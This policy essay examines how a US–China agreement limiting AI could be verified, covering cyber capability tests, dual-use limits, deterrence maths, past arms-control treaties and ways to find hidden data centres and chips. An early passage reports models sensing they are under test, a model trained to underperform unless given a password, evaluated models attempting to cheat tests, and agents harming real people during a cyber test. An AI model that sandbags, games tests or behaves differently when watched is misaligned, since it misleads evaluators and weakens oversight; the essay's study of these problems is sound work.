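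Besides spending more, people can improve a result with a better prompt, which can suggest an approach the model would not have tried. Better tools let the model run programs, keep notes and recover from mistakes. Someone who holds the weights can also train it further on examples of successful attacks. The institute used a simple set-up and no human guidance for Zero Energy. It warned that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

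A model may also do worse on a test because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. A developer could also make a model do worse on purpose. In 2024, Van der Weij and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about hazardous subjects badly unless the prompt contained a password. A government that wanted to pass a treaty test could hand over such a model, and the testers would have to find the hidden ability without knowing the password.

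Failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, even when the model is trying to succeed. A model with a 26% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. A ban on capabilities depends on finding that a model lacks an ability, but tests can only establish that it has one.

Scores can also overstate what a model can do. Every model that AISI has checked for cheating attempted it, for instance by exploiting a fault in the test instead of completing the task. Testers therefore need the full record of what the model did before they accept a success. A test network can also be easier than its builders intended, as the router mistake in Zero Energy showed.

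The choice of testers is also a problem, because they need a model without its safeguards. Washington would have to give Chinese or international testers a model that could be used for attacks, and Beijing would have to give one to American or international testers. The tests can also go wrong. In August 2026, AISI found that its own agents had acted against real people during a cyber test, and it paused its riskiest tests until late September (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

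### Separating attack from defence

Attackers and defenders both need to find software flaws, so it is hard to ban the attacking skill and keep the defending one. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seven teams built AI systems to protect critical software, all of which a ban on finding flaws would have outlawed. Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*.

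Testing a model's ability to attack can also help defenders. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, describes how Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices while attempting attack challenges. Irregular is now reporting those flaws to the people who can fix them.

Negotiators might let models find software flaws but not write working attacks. That limit would also restrict maintainers, who use working attacks to prove that a flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, and check that the patch works. Limiting models' ability to take over whole networks would target attackers more closely, since maintainers have little need for it, but companies also hire specialists to break into their networks to find weaknesses.

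Removing the skill from the model would be harder still. To solve Zero Energy, the Astra models used their knowledge of cryptography, network protocols and how operating systems work, and they built or repaired their own tools. A network engineer needs the same knowledge. Filtering the training data, as Tencent did for Hy4, may not be enough, because a model that understands how programs work can reconstruct much of what the missing material would have taught it. Filtering out enough material to be sure the skill was gone would probably leave the model bad at programming.

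### Biological design tools

General-purpose models pose much the same problem in biology. AISI reports that leading models now far surpass experts with doctorates, who averaged 38% on its biology questions. Those models learned from the textbooks and papers that medical researchers read, and a developer can't easily remove knowledge that would help a poisoner without also removing knowledge that pharmacists need.

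Dangerous capabilities may be easier to separate from useful ones in narrower tools. A biological design tool learns from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and its knowledge of a group of organisms depends heavily on whether it was trained on sequences from that group. The Arc Institute, a Californian research centre, built its Evo 2 model in 2025 without training it on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. The model performed poorly on those viruses but remained capable with viruses that infect bacteria, which researchers hope to use against drug-resistant infections.

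An inspector could check such an exclusion, at least in the data the developer declares, because each genome is either present or absent. There is no comparable list of dangerous computer code to leave out. The exclusion also deprives vaccine researchers who work on human viruses of a useful tool, and anyone with the weights can reverse it by training the model further on the missing sequences.

Biological tools would also fall below a general compute threshold. Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA, so the usual rule of thumb puts its training compute at roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a fiftieth of the threshold that Biden's revoked executive order set for general models, but about 20 times the one it set for biological models. A treaty would also need a separate biological threshold, preferably one that took account of which organisms were in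 the training data.

### Limits on release and use

Governments could instead let developers build dual-use models and control who gets them. Publication is the easiest of these things to observe, since people outside the company can find published weights. A limit on publication could give defenders more time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open-weight models now trail the best private ones by only four to seven months on cyber skills, down from six to ten in 2025. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027.

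A private developer can set finer limits. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also makes the model refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts that seem risky. An outsider would have trouble checking who receives the less restricted version.

A ban on publishing the most capable models would disrupt Chinese developers' business but leave American companies largely unaffected. A cap on compute or capability would constrain American companies first, because they are ahead. Neither government is likely to accept only the limit that suits the other, but they might be able to negotiate a package containing both.

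A release limit would also leave each government free to use its own unpublished models for attacks. Only a limit on use would address that directly, and the two countries have tried one before. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. Security firms recorded fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, although the decline had begun the year before. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

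Whether a theft violated the 2015 agreement depended on the thief's purpose, since the agreement did not cover spying for national security. A promise not to attack power grids with AI would raise a similar problem. An AI agent that breaks into a grid's control system to gather intelligence takes many of the same steps as one preparing an attack, so the grid's engineers would have to guess its purpose.

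## Why an agreement can bind declared programmes and miss hidden ones

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to cap the compute used to train any one model. Each government lists its large data centres, and inspectors confirm that every training run at those sites stays below the cap. Either government could still train a model that exceeds the cap at a data centre it had left off the list.

The standard agreements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) give inspectors the right and the obligation to verify that a country's declaration is correct (every entry is accurate) and complete (nothing is missing), according to IAEA (2013).

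A small random sample can be enough to check whether a declaration is correct. Suppose a plant declares 100 sealed containers of nuclear material, and its operators have secretly removed some of the material from ten of them. An inspector who opens 20 containers at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the ten. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the IAEA aims for a similar chance, 90 to 95%, of detecting the removal of the most sensitive material from declared sites. But opening all 100 containers would not reveal an undeclared plant elsewhere.

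Inspecting declared nuclear material occasionally reveals evidence of hidden material. In 1992, inspectors in North Korea found that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed. They could tell because plutonium carries traces of when it was separated from spent fuel. A data centre holds no comparable trace of a training run done elsewhere.

### When hiding pays

A government that is tempted to hide a programme can compare three quantities. Let g be what it gains if the programme stays secret, c what it loses if others find out, and p the chance that they do. If keeping the agreement counts as zero, the expected result of hiding is (1 − p)g − pc, so hiding pays when

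$$p<\frac{g}{g+c}.$$

A severe penalty can make up for mediocre inspection. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden model is worth 4 units to the government that trains it. If the government would lose only 1 unit from exposure, perhaps through a week of angry statements, it gains on average by hiding the model unless the chance of detection is at least 4/5, or 80%. If it would lose 12 units, perhaps because other countries would stop selling it chips, the required chance of detection drops to 4/16, or 25%.

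The model leaves out several things that make deterrence harder. The table keeps g at 4 and c at 12 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Hiding pays when | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | p < g/(g + c) | 25% |
| Only half of detected violations bring a penalty | p < 2g/(g + c) | 50% |
| A government that complies still has a 10% chance of being punished | p < (g + 0.1c)/(g + c) | 33% |
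| The cheat keeps the gain after exposure | p < g/c | 33% |

The gap between detection and punishment matters most. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront a violator because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In this example, if fewer than a quarter of detections led to a penalty, even the certainty of being caught would not deter anyone.

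False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government has less reason to comply if it expects to be punished anyway. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) leaves false alarms out of its main model but notes that an agreement becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common.

The table's last row matters for AI because a country caught with a forbidden model could delete the weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy. It might then be penalised but still benefit from the model.

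The model also leaves out time. If outsiders have a 10% chance each year of discovering a secret programme, they have a 27% chance of finding it within three years and 77% within 14. A training run of 100 days would have only about a 3% chance of being discovered. The site and its chips would take much longer to assemble, and a government that wanted to keep the risk low would try to do that work before it broke any rule.

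### Inspections that help an attacker

More inspection would raise the chance of detection, and Coe and Vaynman ask why governments so often refuse it. In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches, and the watching state can respond with an attack or an arms race. If inspection revealed nothing except whether the first state was arming, the two could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of a violation at once and respond as it would have without an agreement. It would therefore lose nothing by trying an agreement, and both states would save the cost of arming until a violation occurred.

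Real inspectors see other things too. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may show where its guards stand and how thick its walls are. There is therefore a minimum level of openness, below which cheating pays, and a maximum, above which the inspecting side learns so much that it would rather attack or race ahead than keep the agreement. Writing τ for the chance of detection that a given level of openness provides, a deal is possible only if

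$$\tau_{\min}\le\tau_{\max}.$$

If deterring cheating requires a 60% chance of detection, but inspections with more than a 40% chance would make the inspected country unsafe, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

Better inspection methods can close that gap. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see too much. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed access to only one production facility and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

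For AI, the conflict between detection and secrecy would be severe. To confirm the size of a training run, an inspector might want to read the developer's code and chip records. The code contains the methods competitors would most like to copy, and the same data centre may hold the weights of several models and data belonging to banks and government departments. Engineers are working on checks that would confirm a run's size without revealing its contents. These would serve the same purpose as the sensor at the missile plant.

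A country may also want to hide its weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of its armed forces partly because it would have revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard" and made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. China could have a similar worry about its chips. Outsiders can only roughly estimate how many it has, because smugglers supply a large share. If China declared its chips honestly, Washington would learn the actual number, how well its export controls were working, and which buildings to investigate.

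The two countries would also need different amounts of inspection. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to watch from outside, and they find that the United States wanted inspections during the Cold War partly because the Soviet Union could already learn so much about America without them. Chinese analysts can read American planning applications, company accounts and newspaper investigations, although American intelligence agencies could also hide a project from the newspapers. Washington would probably demand more access than it needed to give, and Beijing could fairly call the demand lopsided.

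Coe and Vaynman apply their theory to arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But that figure doesn't show how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented. A government that says it fears spies may simply intend to cheat, and outsiders often can't tell until archives open.

### Technologies that look alike and turn up everywhere

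Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classify 24 weapons technologies in two ways to explain why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. A technology is distinguishable if observers can easily tell its military form from its civilian form. It is integrated if the armed forces and the economy use it for many different purposes. Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology whose two forms look alike, and a close look reveals more secrets if the technology is integrated.

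| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian forms look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Warships, tanks, artillery |
| Military and civilian forms look alike | Nuclear fuel production | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970, biotechnology since 1953 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table a "dead zone", and satellites show why. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. By then both countries used satellites for so much that neither wanted foreign inspectors examining them, and three rounds of talks failed.

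Nuclear fuel production, like a satellite, can serve civilian or military purposes, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Governments still accepted intrusive inspections. A nuclear plant is expensive and separate from most other activity, so foreign inspectors who visit one learn little about a country's tanks or its car industry.

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone. That seems right for AI as a whole, since the same skills serve attackers and defenders, and both armies and supermarkets use it. But their data exclude components, such as microprocessors, and technologies such as electricity that enhance weapons but are not weapons themselves. AI is mostly a technology of that second kind, so the prediction extends their theory beyond the cases they used to test it.

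The classification also depends on what an agreement limits. Only a few companies can build the largest training clusters, which cost billions of dollars and have fewer uses than AI in general. An agreement that limited only these clusters would resemble nuclear safeguards more than a ban on drones. The resemblance is incomplete, since a uranium plant does one thing while a large cluster often serves many customers, and a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one.

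Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit behaviour when they can't limit the technology, even though nobody can then respond to a violation until the damage is done.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe find in the dead zone, and it has no inspectors. It bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but allows work on the same organisms for vaccines and other peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union joined, served as one of the treaty's three depositaries, and said it was complying. The convention itself did not require a list of laboratories.

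Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. Its institutes and factories employed tens of thousands of people, and it secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. The military also ran its own laboratories.

The first strong public clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The programme came to light only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. American and British specialists toured several of the institutes in January 1991, but their hosts said the suspicious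 equipment was for defensive research. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

In the hiding model, the chance of detection, p, was low because nobody could inspect, and the penalty if caught, c, was low because the convention provided only for a complaint to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Several former participants in the Soviet programme have said they believed the Americans were cheating too. The model gives compliance a value of zero, but a government that believes its rival is cheating would see compliance as a loss. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. Inspections of Soviet sites would have made cheating harder, and inspections of American sites might have removed one of the excuses for it.

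### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq, unlike the Soviet Union, had inspectors in the country while it was cheating. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it declared its research reactors and their fuel, and the IAEA checked them regularly. In the 1980s Iraq also built a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place next to the buildings that inspectors were visiting, in others they had no routine right to enter. The programme remained hidden for most of a decade, until Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War in 1991 gave inspectors exceptional powers.

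Baker attributes this gap in the agency's standard agreements to several assumptions negotiators made around 1970. They expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought most countries lacked the skill to build them, and believed governments would reject inspectors with wide powers. Iraq proved the first two assumptions wrong, and the shock made governments less likely to reject such inspectors.

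Iraq also planned a breakout using declared material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it intended to take uranium from a reactor that the IAEA was monitoring and turn it into a weapon before anyone could intervene. According to Baker, Iraq abandoned the plan because bombing had destroyed other equipment it needed. Checks on declared stocks would probably have revealed the theft, but perhaps not soon enough.

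The IAEA's governing board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspectors should verify that countries' declarations are complete as well as correct (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). In May 1997, according to the IAEA, the board approved a model for a new agreement, the Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it must report uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some restrictions, take samples at other suspicious locations. To keep a plant secret, the country now has to hide it from inspectors who can also check the plant's likely suppliers.

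Inspectors still need to know where to look. Baker counts four countries in which the IAEA investigated plants that turned out to be undeclared. In three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran), the agency acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq after its defeat.

Even the strengthened system often can't reach a conclusion. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) explains that if the agency finds no sign of undeclared material or activity in a country with an Additional Protocol, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there has remained in peaceful use. For 2024, the agency drew that conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries that had both a standard agreement and a protocol. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency was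 still evaluating 61 others. Checking for hidden activity takes a lot of work even when there may be none to find, so an unfinished evaluation doesn't imply wrongdoing.

Iraq later had the opposite problem. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that protected him. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared a coup more than the discovery of weapons. His fear was reasonable, because the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials read the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

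Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Having been fooled once, American analysts took the lack of evidence in 2002 as a sign of skilful concealment, and the United States invaded the following year. A country that has once hidden a large programme may be unable to prove later that it has stopped, at least with the amount of access it can safely allow.

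### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. Ships carried the last of the declared chemicals out of the country in June 2014, during a civil war, and other countries destroyed most of them.

Syria's declaration was incomplete. Within about a year and a half of Syria joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had found traces of nerve agents that Syria could not satisfactorily explain, and Syria amended its declaration repeatedly. In April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. After Bashar al-Assad fell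 from power in December 2024, the new government offered to help find what remained. More than eleven years after the original declaration, the OPCW still had over 100 suspected sites to examine.

The agreement was incomplete, but it removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from Syria and probably saved lives. Syria kept a much smaller amount that was still enough to kill residents of a town. With chemical weapons or a file of model weights, inspectors can account for nearly everything and still miss enough to do serious harm.

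Syria had also concealed a nuclear reactor. Israel bombed the building in 2007, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor. Syria had no Additional Protocol in force.

### The naval treaties between the wars

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size and number of warships without inspectors, and they worked fairly well for over a decade. A battleship took years to build, usually in a shipyard that passers-by could see, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any new one. Coe and Vaynman contrast this success with the failure to limit armies and air forces. A factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so only inspectors could have verified a limit on air forces, and Britain and the United States did not want foreign inspectors.

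Governments cheated on weight, which spies couldn't easily measure. Italy declared its cruiser Gorizia at the treaty limit of 10,000 tons, but the ship weighed more than 11,000. The British found out by luck in August 1936, nearly five years after it entered service, when a fuel explosion near Tangier sent it to a British dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs.

The extra weight gave Italy a better-armoured cruiser but didn't change the balance of naval power. Japan took a more useful approach in the mid-1930s, when it designed two submarine supply ships that shipyards could later convert into aircraft carriers. By early 1942 both were serving as carriers. Supply ships were legal, so an inspector could have confirmed that Japan's declaration was correct while Japan openly prepared its breakout. A data centre that serves chatbot customers raises the same problem, because much of its equipment can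 also train a new model.

The naval treaties ended for political reasons. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and after 1936 it could legally build whatever warships it wanted.

### Agreements that held

The most reliable agreements cover things that are hard to hide. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) and relied on satellites to count them. Similar talks had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think it mattered more that the missiles had moved into underground silos. In the early 1960s, both countries had used the same rockets and launch pads for spaceflight and for war, so a photograph of a pad did little to show which purpose it served. The disagreement matters for AI because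 it bears on whether negotiators should wait for better sensors or ask for civilian and military equipment that is easier to tell apart.

Nuclear tests are even harder to conceal. The international monitoring network, which is designed to have about 300 stations, detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Baker finds no clear violation of a test ban, although a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979, before the network existed, may have been one.

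Other agreements hold because a violation would bring little benefit, and they are easy to keep partly because they require so little. The 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia on nuclear arsenals had no verification measures of its own. American intelligence agencies said they could not always confirm Russian compliance, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because a larger arsenal was expensive to maintain.

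Negotiators can also make cheating less valuable by choosing a generous limit. Coe and Vaynman observe that a country allowed 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowed none, because one extra weapon would matter less. If the United States and China capped their models near today's frontier, a secret model slightly above the cap would give its owner a modest advantage. If they instead gave up models with strong cyber abilities, a single hidden one could be decisive. The stricter limit would prevent more harm if both sides obeyed it, but it would require much better detection.

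In 2014, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned. Russia had been developing it for about five years but had not yet deployed it in large numbers. Even five years later, Russia reportedly had fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet total before the treaty. The monitoring therefore gave Washington a useful warning. But Russia denied the violation and kept the missiles, and the United States withdrew in 2019. This supports part of the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint, since exposure did not bring Russia back into compliance.

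### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

This history makes Baker cautiously optimistic. The strongest inspection systems for nuclear energy, missiles and test bans have no known major failures, while weaker ones missed secret programmes in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. He argues that, with enough preparation, checking large training runs could become about as manageable as checking nuclear materials. Developers would need chips that can report what they have done without revealing secrets, and governments would need to start with a limited system and strengthen it later. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, which would be subject to any such system.

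The Additional Protocol's clean record is weaker evidence than it appears. As Baker acknowledges, the protocol has hardly been tested, because Iran is the only country known to have pursued nuclear weapons while following it. The record would also omit any programme that stayed completely secret.

The nuclear analogy fails in several places that matter for hidden AI programmes:

- Enriching uranium scatters tiny particles that inspectors can find on a wall or in the soil. Training a model leaves nothing of the kind.
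- Nuclear inspectors weigh and count physical objects. AI inspectors might have to judge what a piece of software did or what a model can do, and nuclear arms control offers no method for that.
- The world had seen Hiroshima before governments negotiated nuclear inspections. Some of the dangers of AI are still hypothetical, so governments may accept less intrusion and expense to prevent them.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that trained experts can check a missile against an objective standard, but methods for reading a model's internal workings are not yet good enough to produce conclusions that all specialists would accept. This objection applies most strongly to limits on what models can do. It applies less to a cap on compute, because chips are physical objects.

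AI is easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Uranium and the equipment to process it come from many places, but only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so an inspector could try to track those chips from the factory. Baker's argument depends heavily on this difference and covers only training that needs a very large number of specialised chips. As developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, a growing share of dangerous work would fall outside the system he describes.

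Nuclear inspection also had decades to improve. The IAEA began with research reactors in the late 1950s and took until 1997 to agree on a good method for investigating secret sites. Each country then had to accept the new protocol separately, and 144 countries had a protocol in force by 30 June 2025, according to the IAEA. An AI agreement that started with declared data centres would need a quicker way to extend its inspectors' powers, and the parties would have to agree to it before anyone had caught them hiding something.

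## Finding undeclared computing capacity

Inspectors with the right to enter any building still have to work out which ones to search. People searching for a hidden AI project would look for things it can't do without, such as chips, electricity, cooling and skilled staff, because training a model leaves no particles in the soil. Their chances of finding it depend largely on how big the project has to be.

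### How big a hidden project has to be

Suppose, as before, that each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In a day of 86,400 seconds, 100,000 of these chips do

$$10^{5}\times(4\times10^{14})\times 86{,}400\approx 3.5\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Cooling and other overheads might bring it to 140 MW.

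| Chips | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 1,400 MW |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 MW |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 14 MW |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1.4 MW |

The training run in every row uses the same energy, about 97 gigawatt-hours, so a government can make its site smaller and less conspicuous by using fewer chips for longer. It can't go far below 10,000 chips, because the run would then take several years and the model would be long out of date when it was finished. The figures are close to a minimum for a run of this size, because they assume that no chips break, that the developer gets the model right the first time, and that experiments and inference happen on other chips.

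By the same arithmetic, Huawei's site at Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, would need 36 days. A government that wanted its hidden model within a month would therefore need more computing capacity than Horinger has. If it could wait ten months, an eighth of Horinger's capacity would be enough. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, about 14 times as large as Horinger, would need less than three days. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had 240 MW when Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* compared the largest sites in 2025, and the company planned to expand it to 1.2 GW.

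The site a project needs also shrinks over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If the compute needed for a given ability also falls by two-thirds each year, the power needed for the 290-day project would drop from 14 MW to about 0.6 MW after two years (14 / (1.6² × 3²)). That assumes the project can get the newest chips, which would be difficult for a secret Chinese project.

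### What shows from outside

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the site size at which each detection method stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that warns about the dangers of AI. The limits for images and electricity in this table are based on their estimates.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Smallest site it could plausibly find | Common false alarms |
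|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Chips with no known owner | Any size, but with no address | Broken, resold or miscounted chips |
| Satellite and thermal images | Cooling equipment and waste heat | About 10,000 H100s, or 10 MW | Factories, ordinary data centres |
| Electricity records | A heavy load that hardly varies | About 10 MW, perhaps less with a utility's help | Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores |
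| Purchases and loans | Orders for chips, racks or cooling | One rack, with luck | Legal data centres |
| Personnel | Specialists who drop out of view | Probably a team of a few dozen | Commercial secrecy, permitted military work |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | What a site is for | Any size, if someone talks | Invented or mistaken reports |

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse except for its cooling equipment. The computers at a 10 MW site fit in about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chillers. Towers are rare on buildings that small, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one. A smaller site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

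The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin and comes largely from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so the range from 3.2 to 10 MW is untested. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may also see more than the public research suggests.

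Thermal images help because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers infrared imaging particularly promising for concealed sites. Factories also give off heat, however, and a nationwide search would turn up many of them. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 large buildings. Inspectors would then have 1,000 false alarms and perhaps one hidden site to sort through. If electricity records cleared 98% of the false alarms, about 20 would remain, few enough to inspect.

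Data centres stand out in electricity records because their load is nearly constant day and night, while most shops and offices use far less at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that at least 335 data centres worldwide, and perhaps 1,325, draw more than 10 MW. American officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 MW. A site of 100 chips, drawing 100 kW, would be one customer among millions of ordinary commercial ones.

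These sources of evidence also differ in who controls access to them. Satellites can photograph a site without the country's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites as one advantage of its images that they do not depend on what companies choose to publish. Aircraft can take sharper pictures from the side, but a government can keep them out of its airspace. Electricity records come from the utility, and China's main grid companies are state-owned, so inspectors there would have to request the records from the state they suspect of hiding capacity.

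A government could also generate power away from the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, more than enough for 100,000 H100s. It also warns that methods of detecting underground construction may not distinguish data centres from other underground structures. Others have suggested that governments might hide chips under the sea. When *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examined the idea, it was still unclear whether underwater data centres could train frontier models, and nobody had seriously studied how to detect them by heat, sound or sight.

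### Paper trails and people

Documents can reveal sites that are too small to see from space. In November 2026, loan papers exposed banned Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, including a rack that holds 72 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*. The owner had reportedly pledged the hardware as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The discovery was largely luck, though, and a project with a secret state budget wouldn't need a bank loan that could expose it.

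Public tenders are also of limited use, because a programme that breaks a treaty is unlikely to advertise for suppliers. They are good evidence about ordinary military purchasing. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of documents that the Chinese armed forces published when buying AI products, and concludes that the armed forces are acquiring advanced American chips. Searchers might learn more from companies that sell the less obvious parts of a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking them for their records, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides AI chips.

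Customs data can show that chips were diverted, but not where they ended up. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI finds the difference consistent with smuggling. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000, the $3.2 billion difference would cover about 85,000 chips. But countries sometimes record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, especially when goods pass through a third port.

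A hidden project also needs researchers, who may stop publishing or leave well-known companies without naming their next employer. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. The same inference is weaker in AI, because leading American companies already keep much of their research secret.

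Insiders can tell outsiders what a building is for, which no photograph can do. Suppose 300 people know about a project, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1-0.999^{300}\approx 26\%$$

in one year, and 59% over three. A smaller data centre needs fewer technicians, but not necessarily fewer researchers, so this risk falls more slowly than the site's visibility. The Soviet biological programme, which stayed hidden for years despite its huge staff, is a reason for caution about the assumed rate. An informant may also lie. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied on a defector known as Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile germ laboratories.

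### Counting chips

Instead of searching for a building, officials could look for missing chips. They would begin with a baseline, a list of every advanced chip in each country with its serial number, owner and location. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for uranium. If B is the baseline, A the number of chips added since, R the number exported or destroyed, and E the number inspectors can find now, then the number unaccounted for is

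$$U=B+A-R-E.$$

Tracking new chips should be comparatively easy. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they use. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip's number and track the chip to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if this worked, searchers would have to find only the chips that existed when the agreement began. China's own factories would need inspectors too.

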